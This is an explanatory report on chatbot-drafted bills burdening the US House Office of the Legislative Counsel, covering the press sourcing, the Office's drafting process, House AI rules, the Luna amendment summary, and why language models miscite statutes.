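# AI-drafted bills and the US House Office of the Legislative Counsel

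## What Politico reported and what the House drafting office does

The House Office of the Legislative Counsel (the Office) has a staff of about a hundred people, most of them lawyers, who write bills and amendments for members and committees of the US House of Representatives. They serve both parties and take no side on policy. On 17 August 2026, Owen Dahlkamp reported in Politico's *AI slop is swamping a House office that drafts US laws* that congressional staffers, and the outside groups that supply them with bill text (lobbying firms, companies, unions, advocacy organisations), were asking chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude for legislative language. The results, many of them full of errors, were ending up with the Office. His central claim was that the Office's lawyers can need longer to correct AI-drafted text (proposed statutory language that comes wholly or mostly from a chatbot)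 than to write the bill themselves.

These chatbots run on large language models, which developers train on enormous amounts of text, including statutes and bills, to predict what comes next. Given a prompt, such as a request for a bill on rural ambulances, the model computes how likely each possible next word or word fragment is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The output usually looks like a bill, with a short title and numbered sections, because the training text contained so many bills. But the same process produces both correct and invented citations, and it doesn't check the text against current law unless the chatbot also searches the web or a legal database. A made-up statement or citation that a model presents as real is usually called a hallucination.

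### The sources behind the article

Dahlkamp interviewed eight current and former officials who have worked with the Office, and Politico attributed its report of growing strain to those interviews as a whole. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* gives the fullest account of the rest. Two shorter articles, Gizmodo's *‘It’s Absolutely Terrifying’* and Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol*, differ from it on an important point.

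News outlets differ on who made the claim about time. The Next Web attributes it to one person who has advised the Office on the technology and who said that the Office spends "more time trying to fix AI-drafted legislation" than a fresh draft would take. Gizmodo credits the same words to an anonymous congressional staffer, and Engadget credits the claim to "sources" in the plural. The Next Web's attribution is the most specific and probably the right one. If either The Next Web or Gizmodo is right, the comparison with a fresh draft rests on a single unnamed person, and none of the three outlets mentions that anyone timed the work. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) quotes a milder phrase from Politico's article, that the lawyers must "spend significantly more time reviewing and rewriting the proposals". That is easier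 to believe, and it does not imply that starting afresh would be quicker.

The closest on-the-record statement comes from Warren Burke, who now heads the Office as Legislative Counsel. In March 2026 testimony quoted by The Next Web, Burke wrote that text from outside entities, human or computer, often takes significantly longer to review and revise, and that in the near term the Office was "bracing for AI to expand our workload". The first remark applies to all outside text, not just AI drafts, and the second is a forecast. Burke declined to comment for Dahlkamp's article.

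The claim that AI use is becoming routine in the House has somewhat broader support, since Dahlkamp heard it from four congressional staffers involved in drafting. But the House employs thousands of people, and a reporter looking into AI drafting will tend to find those who have encountered it. Several of the most quotable details each came from one unnamed person. One House staffer called the situation "absolutely terrifying", one staffer said that using AI still feels taboo, and one person who works with the Office gave the example of a bill that defines "state" too narrowly. Politico withheld several names because the people lacked authority to speak on the record.

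The named critics know the work well, though mostly from the outside or from the past. Wade Ballou led the Office from 2016 to 2024 and had drafted there since 1983, on subjects from forestry to pensions, as he recounted in the Library of Congress' *A Congress.gov Interview with Wade Ballou* (2024). He told Dahlkamp that AI misses the distinctions between legal terms. Ari Hershowitz, a lawyer and technologist who has worked with the Office, warned about wrong citations. Charlotte Lee, of the government-software company Granicus, helped design the Comparative Print Suite, House software that shows how a bill would change existing law. Daniel Schuman of the American Governance Institute, a group concerned with how Congress works, said AI is good for many things but cannot draft legislation "that you would want to enact into law". Ballou can speak with more authority than almost anyone about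 what a chatbot is likely to get wrong in a tax bill, but he left before the period the article describes, so he is a less direct witness to what the Office receives in 2026. Burke, whose evidence is the testimony, is the best placed of the people named in the coverage to know what arrives there now.

### What the Office does

Marci Harris of the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that helps legislatures adopt new technology, told Dahlkamp that anyone who talks about Congress's ability to legislate is talking about the House Office of the Legislative Counsel. According to the office, professional drafting in the House began in 1916 as an experiment offered by a research fund at Columbia University. Middleton Beaman, a Columbia law professor, spent the next two years helping the Committee on Ways and Means, which handles taxes, draft several pieces of legislation.

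Congress wrote the Office's present charter, in title 2 of the U.S. Code, in 1970. The Office's purpose is to help the House, its committees and its members achieve "a clear, faithful, and coherent expression of legislative policies". The Speaker appoints the Legislative Counsel without regard to party and can remove the Counsel. The Office's lawyers may not argue for or against any legislation, except that the Speaker or a committee may ask the Office to comment on a proposal that directly affects the Office's functions.

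The Office's job differs from a policy adviser's. An adviser on a member's staff might say that federal grants for rural ambulances are a good idea, a waste of money, or a vote-winner in the district. The Office's lawyer offers no opinion on these questions, but tries to establish exactly what the member intends and write text that will have that legal effect. The lawyer may still have to give the member unwelcome news, because the Office helps its clients analyse what a proposal would do, including when it would fail to do what they want.

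The House Office of the Legislative Counsel can serve members of both parties only if its lawyers keep secrets. Its charter puts all communications between the Office and a member or committee under the attorney-client relationship. In a 2009 description of its work, the Office said it will not disclose even the existence of a request unless the client indicates otherwise. It also said that a lawyer who has drafted a committee's bill routinely drafts floor amendments for members on every side of the issues in it. Confidentiality also limits what outsiders can learn about AI-drafted text. The Office cannot give a reporter a bad draft with its corrections marked unless the client agrees, and few clients would want to. This may partly explain why the public evidence consists largely of recollections and general descriptions.

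The Office's 1970 charter requires it, when a member asks, to prepare drafts of legislation and to give advice on drafts "prepared by others". The charter does not distinguish between authors, so a member who sends in AI-drafted text is asking for a service the Office exists to provide. With the Speaker's approval, the Legislative Counsel may place reasonable restrictions on the share of the Office's resources that goes to any one member. Such restrictions could hold back a single office that sent in a very large amount of text, but they would do little about a moderate increase from several hundred offices at once.

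### From an idea to an introduced bill

Suppose a member hears from constituents that ambulances in rural counties keep breaking down, and decides that the federal government should help pay for new ones. Anyone may suggest such an idea or help write the text, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introducing a House Bill or Resolution* (2023), a guide by Congress's research staff, but only a member can introduce the bill.

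The member's staffer sends the Office a request, the term for any single drafting job, such as a bill or an amendment. In *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, Burke told House appropriators in April 2025 that the Office prepared 30,494 bills in the 118th Congress (the two-year term of 2023–2024), while members introduced 10,564. The ambulance request goes to a lawyer who specialises in that area of law. It may have to wait, because the Office gives priority to legislation about to come up in committee, on the floor or in negotiations with the Senate, as the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Legislative Counsel* explains.

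Text written outside the office enters mainly at this point. A request may be a paragraph of plain English, or it may come with several pages that look like finished statute. The staffer may have written those pages or received them from an outside group, and either may have used a chatbot. The lawyer who receives the request can't be certain who wrote the pages or whether a chatbot was involved.

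Since about the start of 2025, clients who already have text have been able to ask the Office to put it into proper form without any legal review. Burke told the appropriators that this was the Office's first "formatting only" track, and that the Office set it up because not every client wants full review and the lawyers' time should go to those who do. This is a sensible way to allocate the lawyers' time, but it means that a draft can look like the Office's work even though no lawyer there has checked whether it would do what its sponsor intends.

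If the member does want legal review, the lawyer starts with questions. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026), a guide that the Office revised in June, lists the ones that need answers before a draft can work. For the ambulance bill they would run roughly as follows:

- Who can get the money? Counties only, or private ambulance companies as well?
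- Which federal agency runs the programme, or should the bill create a new one?
- What happens to a county that spends its grant on something else? If there is a penalty, is it civil or criminal?
- When does the programme begin, and how long will the agency need to prepare?
- Does an existing law already cover some of this, and would the new policy conflict with it?

Each of these is a policy choice that the lawyer may raise but may not make. A staffer whose idea goes no further than "grants for ambulances" has to go back to the member, or to the people who suggested it. A chatbot given the same few words can produce a complete bill without asking anyone these questions, and the text will then contain choices that nobody in the member's office consciously made.

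The lawyer starts drafting once the questions are answered. The Office's usual starting template puts the general rule first, then exceptions, special rules and transitional rules, with definitions and any effective date towards the end. The lawyer also decides whether the programme should be a new, standalone law or part of an existing health statute. If it goes into an existing statute, the bill needs amendatory instructions, which specify exactly which words to strike, insert or replace. The new words must also fit the definitions and enforcement provisions that already apply to that part of the statute.

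The draft goes back to the staffer, and several versions may follow. More outside text can come in at this stage, for instance when an interested group sees the draft and sends back a paragraph to add. Burke described working sessions between lawyers and staffers as the main way the Office teaches staff to understand and explain legislation, and said that excessive workload already left too little time for these sessions. Engadget reports that Dahlkamp's sources worry that staffers who draft with AI no longer have to "learn the issue as deeply". If both are right, these staffers learn less from drafting, and the lawyers are too busy to teach them what they missed.

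The Office had decades of experience with other people's drafts before ChatGPT existed, including drafts that arrived before anyone had settled the policy. TaxProf Blog describes how tax bills were written under Ward Hussey, the Office's principal tax drafter for much of the postwar period. Members and expert staff first agreed on the concept. Hussey then grilled the staff about consequences and alternatives, and only then did he and a colleague write statutory language. The Ways and Means Committee stopped debating tax bills purely as concepts in the mid-1990s, when it began to require legislative language beforehand, and over time more proposals came from outside groups. Shu-Yi Oei and Leigh Osofsky documented the change in 2019 through interviews with government tax counsels. Before chatbots, producing ten pages of plausible statute took some effort and usually some legal training, which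 limited the number of drafts.

Once the ambulance bill is ready, the member signs it and drops it into the hopper, a wooden box at the bill clerk's desk on the House floor, or has it submitted electronically through the eHopper, as the House Republican Cloakroom's *Electronic Submission Guidelines* call it. The bill must come with a statement of its constitutional authority. The clerk checks that the statement is included but does not judge its content. The bill then gets a number and goes to a committee, normally on the same day, and from then on the sponsor cannot change it, even to fix a trivial error. Any mistake stays in the bill until a committee or the full House amends it, or until the member introduces a corrected version as a new bill.

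A member can also skip the Office, since no House rule requires its involvement in a bill. Members may introduce text on behalf of someone else, and can acknowledge this by adding "by request" after their own name. But in February 2023, the Congressional Research Service called use of the Office by members and staff "nearly universal". This was less than three months after ChatGPT's release, so the phrase describes habits from before chatbots were common in offices.

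Members find it harder to bypass the Office's lawyers when they offer amendments on the House floor. The House Rules Committee, which decides which amendments to most major bills the House will debate, asks members to submit them in a form that the Office provides. Amendments come in bursts, and Burke reported that members filed more than 1,387 with the committee for the 2025 annual defence bill. A staffer with a chatbot-written amendment due that afternoon therefore still needs the Office when its lawyers are busiest.

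Most bills never reach a vote. The Next Web reports that among those that have, in either chamber, Dahlkamp found none written entirely by AI. The known problem is therefore limited to drafts on their way into Congress, not enacted laws. But the finding is narrow, because a bill that began in a chatbot and that the Office then half rewrote would not count as entirely AI-written. The Congressional Research Service guide also lists no requirement that a sponsor disclose who or what wrote the text.

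## Who drafts bills with chatbots, and what is disclosed

Sponsors have no known duty to disclose how they produced a bill, so nobody outside the Office can count AI-drafted bills. The public evidence about who produces them consists of interviews and one staffer's copying mistake.

### Congressional staff

*Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, published by The Washington Post in August 2026, draws on interviews with more than two dozen lawmakers and staffers and on internal House and Senate AI policies that the newspaper obtained. It found people across the Capitol using chatbots to write speeches and news releases, sort constituent mail, prepare hearing questions and draft amendments.

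Most of the examples have little to do with drafting law. Sydney Broome, press secretary to Rep. Cleo Fields, asked Claude for the television stations, newspapers and reporters in a city she didn't know well, and estimates that AI saves her three or four hours a week. While working on a housing bill, Rep. Mike Flood asked a chatbot where private equity firms were buying single-family homes. Such research can affect what a bill does, but it produces no statutory text for the Office to correct.

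Only one of the congressional aides whom the newspaper describes individually writes legislative language with AI. He is a Republican subcommittee aide who uses Microsoft's Copilot to write amendments to the annual spending bills. Many of these amendments are only a sentence or two long, and they either move money from one account to another or forbid an agency to spend money on some activity. A chatbot has less to get wrong in such an amendment than in a bill that sets up a new grant programme, so we may not learn much from his experience about the drafts that Politico's sources complained about.

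The other direct evidence from staff comes from four staffers who told Politico that AI use was becoming routine. In January 2023, Rep. Ted Lieu introduced a nonbinding resolution about AI and publicized that he had used AI to write it. The Committee on House Administration, which oversees the chamber's internal operations, calls it the first federal legislation written by AI.

The closest thing to a count of AI use in the House is the number of Copilot licences. The House bought 6,000 in the summer of 2025 and let offices sign up from January 2026. According to The Washington Post, roughly half are now in use, and House officials have extended the deal. But the figure doesn't show whether staff use Copilot to draft bills or for other tasks, such as editing emails, and it excludes every other chatbot. One former senior House staffer said his office subscribed to both ChatGPT and Claude, and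 another aide keeps years of his contacts with reporters in a personal Claude account. The count of about 3,000 active licences therefore probably understates how many people in the House use AI. It greatly overstates how many use it to draft bills, unless drafting is far more common among staff than the interviews suggest.

Use also varies widely between offices. Aubrey Wilson, who trains congressional offices for the POPVOX Foundation, told Tews (2026) in *Can Congress Use AI?* that some offices have fully adopted the tools, some members have banned them, and many staffers have still never written a prompt. Wilson recalled that one of the most common early uses was thinking up acronyms for the names of bills.

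### Outside groups

There is much less evidence on outside groups. The Next Web cites Politico's finding that both staffers and outside groups use ChatGPT and Claude to write legislation. It also quotes Charlotte Lee of Granicus, who said that "members and interest groups get to write things with AI" while the Office's lawyers cannot use commercially available tools. Neither statement includes any figures or the name of a group or bill. Burke's March testimony doesn't distinguish AI drafts from other outside text.

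Still, outside groups are probably drafting bills with chatbots. They supplied bill text long before chatbots existed, and the House's rules on AI do not apply to them. Some already use AI to lobby in other ways. According to the Committee on House Administration, an advocacy campaign in February 2024 phoned many congressional offices using AI-generated voices of people who had died from gun violence. The committee reports that members' offices received AI-generated calls several more times over the next year.

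A large trade association can have its own lawyers check a chatbot's draft before it goes to a member of Congress. A small charity that can't afford a legislative lawyer may now send ten pages of draft statute where it would once have sent a letter. If most of the growth in AI drafting comes from groups like the charity, the Office will receive more text that no lawyer has read. This is a guess about incentives, and no one has published data that would test it.

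### The House's rules on AI

The House's internal AI policy is House Information Technology Policy 8 (HITPOL 8). The Chief Administrative Officer (CAO), whose staff run the House's computer systems, wrote it with the Committee on House Administration (CHA). The committee approved it between July and September 2024 (Committee on House Administration, 2024), and ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, gives 28 August as the date it took effect. The committee announced the policy publicly on 19 September in *CHA, CAO Announce House of Representatives AI Policy* (2024).

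HITPOL 8 sets out permitted and prohibited uses of AI and lets staff propose new tools and uses for review. The committee committed to reviewing the policy at least once a year to keep up with the technology. An earlier committee report listed five guardrails for AI in the House, including human oversight and testing, according to FedScoop's *Congressional panel outlines five guardrails for AI use in House*.

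House staff may use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and Copilot is available throughout the House. The Senate has approved ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot but not Claude. Wilson told Tews that this difference causes confusion when House and Senate staff compare notes. The difference also makes the approved lists a weak control on legislative text, since many bills have sponsors in both chambers. A House aide can draft a bill with Claude and email it to a Senate colleague, who may use the draft even though Claude is not approved there.

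The Washington Post lists four things that current House guidance puts off limits:

- entering sensitive material, such as constituents' personal information, into a chatbot
- generating deepfakes
- making personnel decisions
- "finalizing legislation"

Individual offices can add stricter rules. In principle, an office must have a written AI policy before it gets Copilot. One template, *Generative AI Use Policy*, has sections on prohibited uses and compliance, and an agreement for staff to acknowledge. Sen. Elissa Slotkin's office bars staff from using AI to generate "final products" such as floor speeches, requires training, and holds unannounced checks. It is not clear how many offices have a written policy.

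### What "finalising" a bill can mean

The ban on finalising legislation is the only one of the four that deals with drafting. A chatbot may help to write a bill, but a person must complete the final version. The newspaper's account does not define "finalise", and the word could mean several things once a draft goes to the Office.

Suppose the staffer with the rural ambulance bill asks Claude for a complete draft and sends it, unread, to the Office for full legal review. A lawyer there questions the policy, rewrites the text and sends it back, and the member signs it. The staffer has complied with the rule because people finalised the bill, even though a chatbot wrote every word the Office received. On this reading, the Office's lawyers make the staffer compliant by doing the work that Politico's sources complained about.

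The rule applies more strongly when the client asks only for formatting, not legal review. If the staffer hasn't read the draft closely either, no person has carefully considered the legal language, and it seems fair to say the chatbot finalised it. The same is true if the staffer bypasses the Office and the member introduces the chatbot's text unchanged.

The ban makes most sense if it requires someone to have read and understood the final text before the member introduces the bill. If the member's signature were enough to finalise a bill, no one could ever break the rule, because a chatbot can't sign a bill or put it in the hopper. Requiring someone to understand the final text is a reasonable standard, but it doesn't protect the Office from the drafts it receives.

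Rep. Norma Torres, a member of the Committee on House Administration, took a stricter view of responsibility in a statement to Politico. According to The Next Web, she said that members and their aides must answer for the bills they put forward, and that this duty "cannot be outsourced to a chatbot". She is right about accountability, since voters can't remove a chatbot or a lawyer at the Office. But her statement concerns bills when they are introduced, and a member can take full responsibility for a bill at that stage even if she sent the Office a very poor first draft.

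Enforcement appears to be almost nonexistent. A staffer who breaks the House rules could in theory lose access to AI tools, lose their job, be fined or be imprisoned. No one The Washington Post asked knew of a case in which the House or Senate had formally disciplined a staffer under those rules. A spokesperson for the Chief Administrative Officer would not comment on potential enforcement, so some cases may have stayed private. Most staffers said they did not know the rules, and the former senior staffer whose office had both ChatGPT and Claude described a "free-for-all". Violations come to light mainly when staffers report themselves or a colleague.

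### The Luna amendment

In June 2026 the office of Rep. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, left evidence of a chatbot in the public record. Luna had filed an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. The sponsor's office supplies a short summary of each amendment, which appears on the House Rules Committee's website. Luna's summary began with a garbled line about "example specific factors" and a bill numbered H.R. 100, followed by the time 11:25 AM and the words "Claude responded:".

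On 24 June, Washington Post reporter John Hudson posted a screenshot and joked that Luna had used Claude to write her amendment. She replied several times, and her answers changed.

Engadget's *C'mon, you don't need an AI to check your spelling* recounts her first response, which was that her staff "used AI to correct a draft text and didn't edit", and that this was no shock because most staff use it. Those posts later disappeared, and she wrote instead that staff had used AI only to check the spelling and grammar of the summary, not on the amendment. The Advocate (2026) reproduces a post in which she wrote that "NO Legislation is ever drafted with AI", because all House bill text comes from the Office, which may not use it. In the same post she called the screenshot "an AI summary of the bill". She later told The Washington Post that many staff use ChatGPT, Claude or Grok, that her staffer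 prefers Claude, and that there was "nothing illegal about him doing a summary". She also said that she had told her staff to double-check.

The documents support her distinction between summary and text. The amendment itself, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), is time-stamped 3:57 p.m. on 22 June. Its file name on the committee's website ends in digits that look like an upload time of 11:26 a.m. on 23 June, one minute after the time in the stray line. If so, the legal text was complete by the previous afternoon, and the staffer asked Claude for a summary just before filing. A file path in the text's footer includes the letters "HLC", presumably for House Legislative Counsel, so the final wording very probably came from the Office's own system. The documents don't show what Luna's staff sent to the Office before the afternoon of the 22nd, which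 may have been a paragraph of plain English or several pages from Claude.

Her spellcheck explanation is harder to accept. The Verge's *Congresswoman denies staff used AI to write defense funding amendment* quotes the text after "Claude responded:", which is the start of a complete summary in the committee's usual style. The fragment before it looks like the end of the staffer's prompt. Other summaries on the committee's list use the same formula, "Identical to H.R." and a number, so he may have pasted in an example of the format, with H.R. 100 as a placeholder. He could have given Claude a rough summary to correct, but he more likely asked it to write one, as Luna's later remarks also imply.

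Her general claim that AI never drafts legislation is wrong. Lieu's resolution and the subcommittee aide's appropriations amendments are counterexamples. The Office's involvement doesn't make the claim true, because the Office works from drafts that other people supply. Any limits on its own lawyers' use of AI don't affect how a staffer or lobbyist produced those drafts.

The episode did the amendment no visible harm. House Rules Committee Democrats' *H.R. 8800* (2026) lists it as number 1,239 of 1,400 and marks it late but "Made in Order", meaning that the committee allowed the House to consider it. The House voted down the terms for debating the defence bill on 30 June, but a second attempt to bring up the bill succeeded on 21 July by 214 votes to 211. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* shows that Rep. Mike Rogers, who chairs the Armed Services Committee, then offered Luna's proposal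 in a package with dozens of others, and that the House adopted the package by voice vote. The House had passed the bill by 22 July, the date of *Luttrell Applauds House Passage of Annual Defense Bill* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Morgan Luttrell. The bill still needed the Senate's agreement to become law.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1641* (2026) notes that someone reportedly corrected the summary. The only change seems to have been deleting the stray line. The summary now on the committee's list matches, word for word, the part of Claude's output that The Verge quoted. The Cloakroom used the same two sentences to describe the amendment to Republican members.

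Those sentences correctly describe the amendment as requiring the Secretary of Defense to designate the department's work at the border with Mexico as a named operation, with its own line in the budget request. (The Advocate, citing Forbes, wrongly reported that the amendment would redirect military resources to the border.) But the summary leaves out two limits in the legal text, an omission a hurried human could easily have made too. The text covers only work "in support of civil authorities", and its definition of that phrase excludes support for civilian law enforcement agencies. A member who read only the summary would think the amendment broader than it is.

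The incident is better evidence about disclosure than about AI-drafted law, because the mistake was in a summary, which has no legal force. The staffer broke no House rule by using Claude and had no duty to mention it. People outside the office found out only because he started copying its output one line too early.

### Why use stays hidden

A staffer who sends AI-drafted text to the Office has little reason to mention where it came from. No House rule in the public accounts of HITPOL 8 requires anyone to tell the Office, and many staffers are unsure whether they have followed the existing rules. One told Politico that colleagues who use AI tend not to talk about it. Broome, who uses Claude only for research, called using it to write in her boss's name "a bit of a gray area". A Republican press secretary told The Washington Post that she had caught her assistant using AI against their office's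 policy. In an office with such a policy, admitting to chatbot use could get a staffer into trouble.

The person who sends a draft to the Office often doesn't know whether a chatbot wrote it. Suppose an ambulance makers' association wants the rural grants bill. A junior employee of the association generates a draft with ChatGPT, and its lobbyist changes some wording and emails the draft to the member's legislative assistant. The assistant adds a section and forwards the file to the Office. If a lawyer at the Office asks whether a chatbot wrote the text, the assistant can truthfully answer that she wrote one section and got the rest from the association. The lobbyist may not know much more than she does.

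AI features in ordinary office software make it even harder to tell who uses AI to draft. When the Committee on House Administration reviewed the House's suppliers in 2023, it found that AI was already spreading throughout the chamber's operations because companies were adding it to products that staff used every day. A staffer who accepts a suggested rewrite of a paragraph in a word processor may not think of it as AI drafting, and would probably answer "no" if asked on a form whether they had used AI.

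Some members want the executive branch to be more open about its use of AI than the House requires its own staff to be. Rep. Sara Jacobs of California filed an amendment to the same defence bill as Luna. Her *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (House Rules Committee, 2026) would require Defense Department officials to disclose whether and how they had used generative AI to prepare a report or briefing for Congress. The House could ask a similar question of people who send drafts to the Office, though an assistant sending a draft may not know the answer.

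### Lobbying reports and AI detectors

Federal lobbying law does not require lobbyists to disclose that they drafted a bill or how they drafted it. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, registered lobbying firms and organisations file quarterly reports that identify the client, the issues and, where practicable, the bills they lobbied on. They also report which chambers or agencies they contacted, who did the lobbying, and roughly how much money was involved. The Act counts preparation for a lobbying contact as lobbying activity, so the total should include the cost of drafting a bill for a member's office, but filers do not have to attach the draft.

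The reports would come too late for the Office in any case, since they are due 20 days after the end of each quarter. Many people who send text to Congress never file one. For example, someone does not count as a client's lobbyist under the Act if they spend less than a fifth of their time working for that client on lobbying.

That leaves software that tries to recognise AI writing from the text alone. Some detectors measure how predictable each word is to a language model, on the theory that models choose likely words more consistently than people do. Others are classifiers trained on many human-written and machine-written passages. The best detectors are now very accurate on ordinary prose. In 2025 Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago tested several on text such as news articles, reviews, novels and résumés, and found that the strongest commercial detector almost never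 mistook human writing for AI writing or AI writing for human writing.

They did not test legislation, and there are good reasons to expect worse results on it. Luna's amendment opens with a phrase that appears in many federal statutes: "Not later than 180 days after the date of the enactment of this Act". Lawyers at the Office use it by convention, and chatbots reproduce it because their training data included thousands of examples, so a detector that relies on predictability will tend to flag it whoever wrote it. A classifier trained on a large collection of statutes might do better, particularly on passages such as findings or a statement of purpose, where the drafter had real choices to make. But it would still have trouble with a draft that a lobbyist and a staffer had each partly rewritten.

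A detector's result would also be of limited use to the lawyer who has the draft. It can't establish who used the chatbot, whether they checked the output, or whether the text is legally sound. Someone may have corrected an AI-drafted bill line by line, and a human-written bill may cite a statute that Congress has repealed, so the lawyer has to check both.

Detectors would be more useful for estimating how common AI-drafted text has become. A researcher could run one on drafts the Office received before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, almost none of which can have come from a chatbot, to measure how often it wrongly flags human work. The researcher could then compare that rate with the share of 2026 drafts it flags. Published bills are a poor substitute because the Office's lawyers have usually rewritten them. The incoming drafts are confidential, so only the Office could run this test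 or permit someone else to run it.

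## Wrong citations to existing law

Many bills amend existing laws, and a draft that cites those laws wrongly can change the wrong one or change nothing. Congress usually amends a law by passing amendatory instructions, such as an instruction to insert certain words after a particular word in a particular paragraph, rather than by re-enacting the whole law with the changes included.

Rep. John Larson's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–34* (2026), dated 29 June, would change paragraph (1) of section 234(a) of the Social Security Act, adding the words "by rule in accordance with section 553 of title 5, United States Code" after the word "shall". His instruction also gives the paragraph's number in the United States Code, 42 U.S.C. 434(a)(1), in parentheses. Paragraph (1) requires the Commissioner of Social Security to run experiments in the disability insurance programme. Under the amendment,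 the Commissioner would first have to publish a proposal and take public comments, following the procedure in section 553. The instruction works only if the paragraph still has that number and the word "shall" is where Larson expected it.

Punctuation needs the same care. Larson also wanted to add paragraphs (5) and (6) to a list in the bill that ended at (4), so several lines of his amendment only change full stops to semicolons.

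### When a bill amends the Code and when it amends an Act

Larson's sentence cites the Social Security Act by name, with the Code number in parentheses, but cites title 5 of the United States Code directly.

The Code arranges the general and permanent federal laws by subject in 53 titles. Congress has enacted 27 of these, including title 5, as law in their own right and repealed the separate Acts they replaced. These are called positive-law titles. The other titles are editorial arrangements, in which the Office of the Law Revision Counsel, a House office separate from the one that drafts bills, sorts sections from many different Acts under Code numbers. The Acts remain the law, so if the Code and the original statute differ in such a title, the statute prevails. *Positive Law Codification*, published by the Office of the Law Revision Counsel, gives title 42, which contains the Social Security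 Act, as its example of a title that is not positive law.

Under the drafting guide of the House Office of the Legislative Counsel, a bill therefore amends a positive-law title directly. Otherwise, it amends the underlying Act, typically cited by its short title, and the Code number in parentheses only helps the reader. Drafters often need the second form because positive-law titles hold only 25 percent of the Code's content, according to slides from the Office of the Law Revision Counsel (2025).

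### A worked example

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, traditionally does not pay for hearing aids. The exclusion is in section 1862 of the Social Security Act, which lists what Medicare will not cover. The Code prints that section at 42 U.S.C. 1395y. Suppose a member wants to remove the exclusion. Since title 42 is not positive law, the instruction has to amend the Act:

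> Section 1862(a)(7) of the Social Security Act (42 U.S.C. 1395y(a)(7)) is amended by striking "hearing aids or examinations therefor,".

No formula converts a section's number in the Social Security Act into its number in the Code. The Code number is 200 higher for Larson's section 234 (434) and for section 401 (601), but not for section 1862, which is part of Medicare. Congress created Medicare in 1965, thirty years after the original Act, and the Code's editors had to fit its sections in at number 1395 followed by letters.

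A drafter who swaps the two numbers gets a wrong citation either way. The Social Security Act has no section 1395y, and section 1862 of title 42 sets out the functions of the National Science Foundation.

The two versions can also differ in wording. When the editors put a section of an Act into a title that is not positive law, they rewrite its cross-references to match the Code. The Office of the Law Revision Counsel's *Detailed Guide to the United States Code Content and Features* calls this "translation". For example, the paragraph that excludes hearing aids also mentions eyewear described in "section 1861(s)(8)", which the Code prints as "section 1395x(s)(8) of this title". Anyone who copies the Code's version into an instruction to strike text is asking Congress to strike words that are not in the Act. The Act as originally printed is also unreliable because it is not updated after enactment.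 The drafter needs a current compilation of the Act itself. The Office of the Legislative Counsel maintains these for statutes outside the positive-law titles, and a selection is available online.

Amending the criminal code is simpler because Congress enacted title 18 as positive law in 1948, so there is no separate Act to name. In August 2025, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8* (Ansari, 2025) proposed a specific offence of impersonating a federal official with AI. Its instruction begins "Section 912 of title 18, United States Code, is amended".

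### How a citation fails

| Failure | Example | Effect if Congress enacts it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The section does not exist | "Section 1395y of the Social Security Act" | There is nothing to amend, so the change may have no effect | Within Hershowitz's warning |
| The section exists but covers another subject | "Section 1862 of title 42" | An instruction to strike words fails; an instruction to add words changes the wrong law | Within Hershowitz's warning |
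| Congress has renumbered or repealed the section | An old section number copied from an old document | The bill amends whatever now has that number, or text that is no longer law | Within Hershowitz's warning |
| The words to strike are not in the current text | Striking "hearing aids *and* examinations therefor" | The exclusion may stay in force | Inferred from drafting practice |
| Cross-references still use the old numbering | A new subsection (a), with later references to "(a)" left alone | Later provisions apply to the wrong subsection | Inferred from drafting practice |

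Politico's sources described the problem only in general terms. Legal technologist Ari Hershowitz warned about incorrect statutory references, a category that covers the first three rows. He is not reported to have divided them this way, so the division is an inference, as are the legal effects in all five rows.

If an instruction to strike words cites the wrong section, the words almost certainly won't be there, and anyone who tries to make the change will notice the error. But an instruction to add a paragraph at the end of a section can be carried out in any section, so a wrong citation may go unnoticed. For example, a bill that confused the two numbers for Medicare's exclusions could add a rule about hearing aids to the section on the National Science Foundation's functions.

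Renumbering causes errors because it makes once-correct citations wrong. The Office of the Law Revision Counsel gives the example of a section of the 1974 disaster relief law that Congress enacted as section 413 and renumbered as section 416 in 1988. Section 413 is now about food supplies. Repeal can be just as easy to miss, since Congress sometimes repeals an Act and restates it in a positive-law title. It did this in 2014 with the National Historic Preservation Act, which is now part of title 54. Lawyers still say "section 106 review", after the old Act's best-known provision, but a bill would now have to cite section 306108 of title 54.

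Cross-references are laborious even for careful drafters. In June 2026 Rep. Pete Sessions filed an amendment with the House Rules Committee that put a new subsection at the start of a section of the annual defence bill. All four existing subsections needed new letters, and three references to "(a)" had to become "(b)". If he had missed those references, they would have pointed to his new subsection instead of the original (a). In text that a bill adds to an existing law, "this Act" means the law that the bill amends, so a chatbot that uses the phrase to mean the new bill has written a wrong cross-reference even if all its numbers are right.

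### Why language models make these errors

Section numbers are nearly arbitrary, so a model can't infer one from a provision's subject. It can produce "1395y" after "42 U.S.C." in a passage on Medicare exclusions because its training text contained that combination many times. For a rarely discussed provision, the most probable number may look right but be wrong.

Models make more of these errors at the level of detail that amendatory instructions need. *CLaw* (2025) tested whether models could identify provisions of Chinese statutes. Averaged across the models, accuracy for paragraphs was about a third of accuracy for whole articles. Some answers gave text from an outdated version of the law. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a classification of legal errors by AI systems, has a separate category for citations with the correct law and article but the wrong paragraph or item. A bill with that error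 would amend the wrong item in Medicare's list of exclusions.

Training text also mixes law from many years. Decades of documents refer to section 106 of the National Historic Preservation Act, and far fewer use the section's new number. Court opinions and articles often cite the Code even where a bill would have to cite the Act. A model may therefore learn how lawyers usually refer to a law without learning how a bill should amend it.

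Search helps because the chatbot can copy the number and the words instead of recalling them. But it has to use the search tool, find the right provision and open the right version. A web search for Medicare's exclusions may well return the Code's text, with its translated cross-references, when the drafter needs the text of the Act. A suitable legal database would hold current compilations of Acts, match each section to its Code number, and show the date of the text.

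### Measured accuracy

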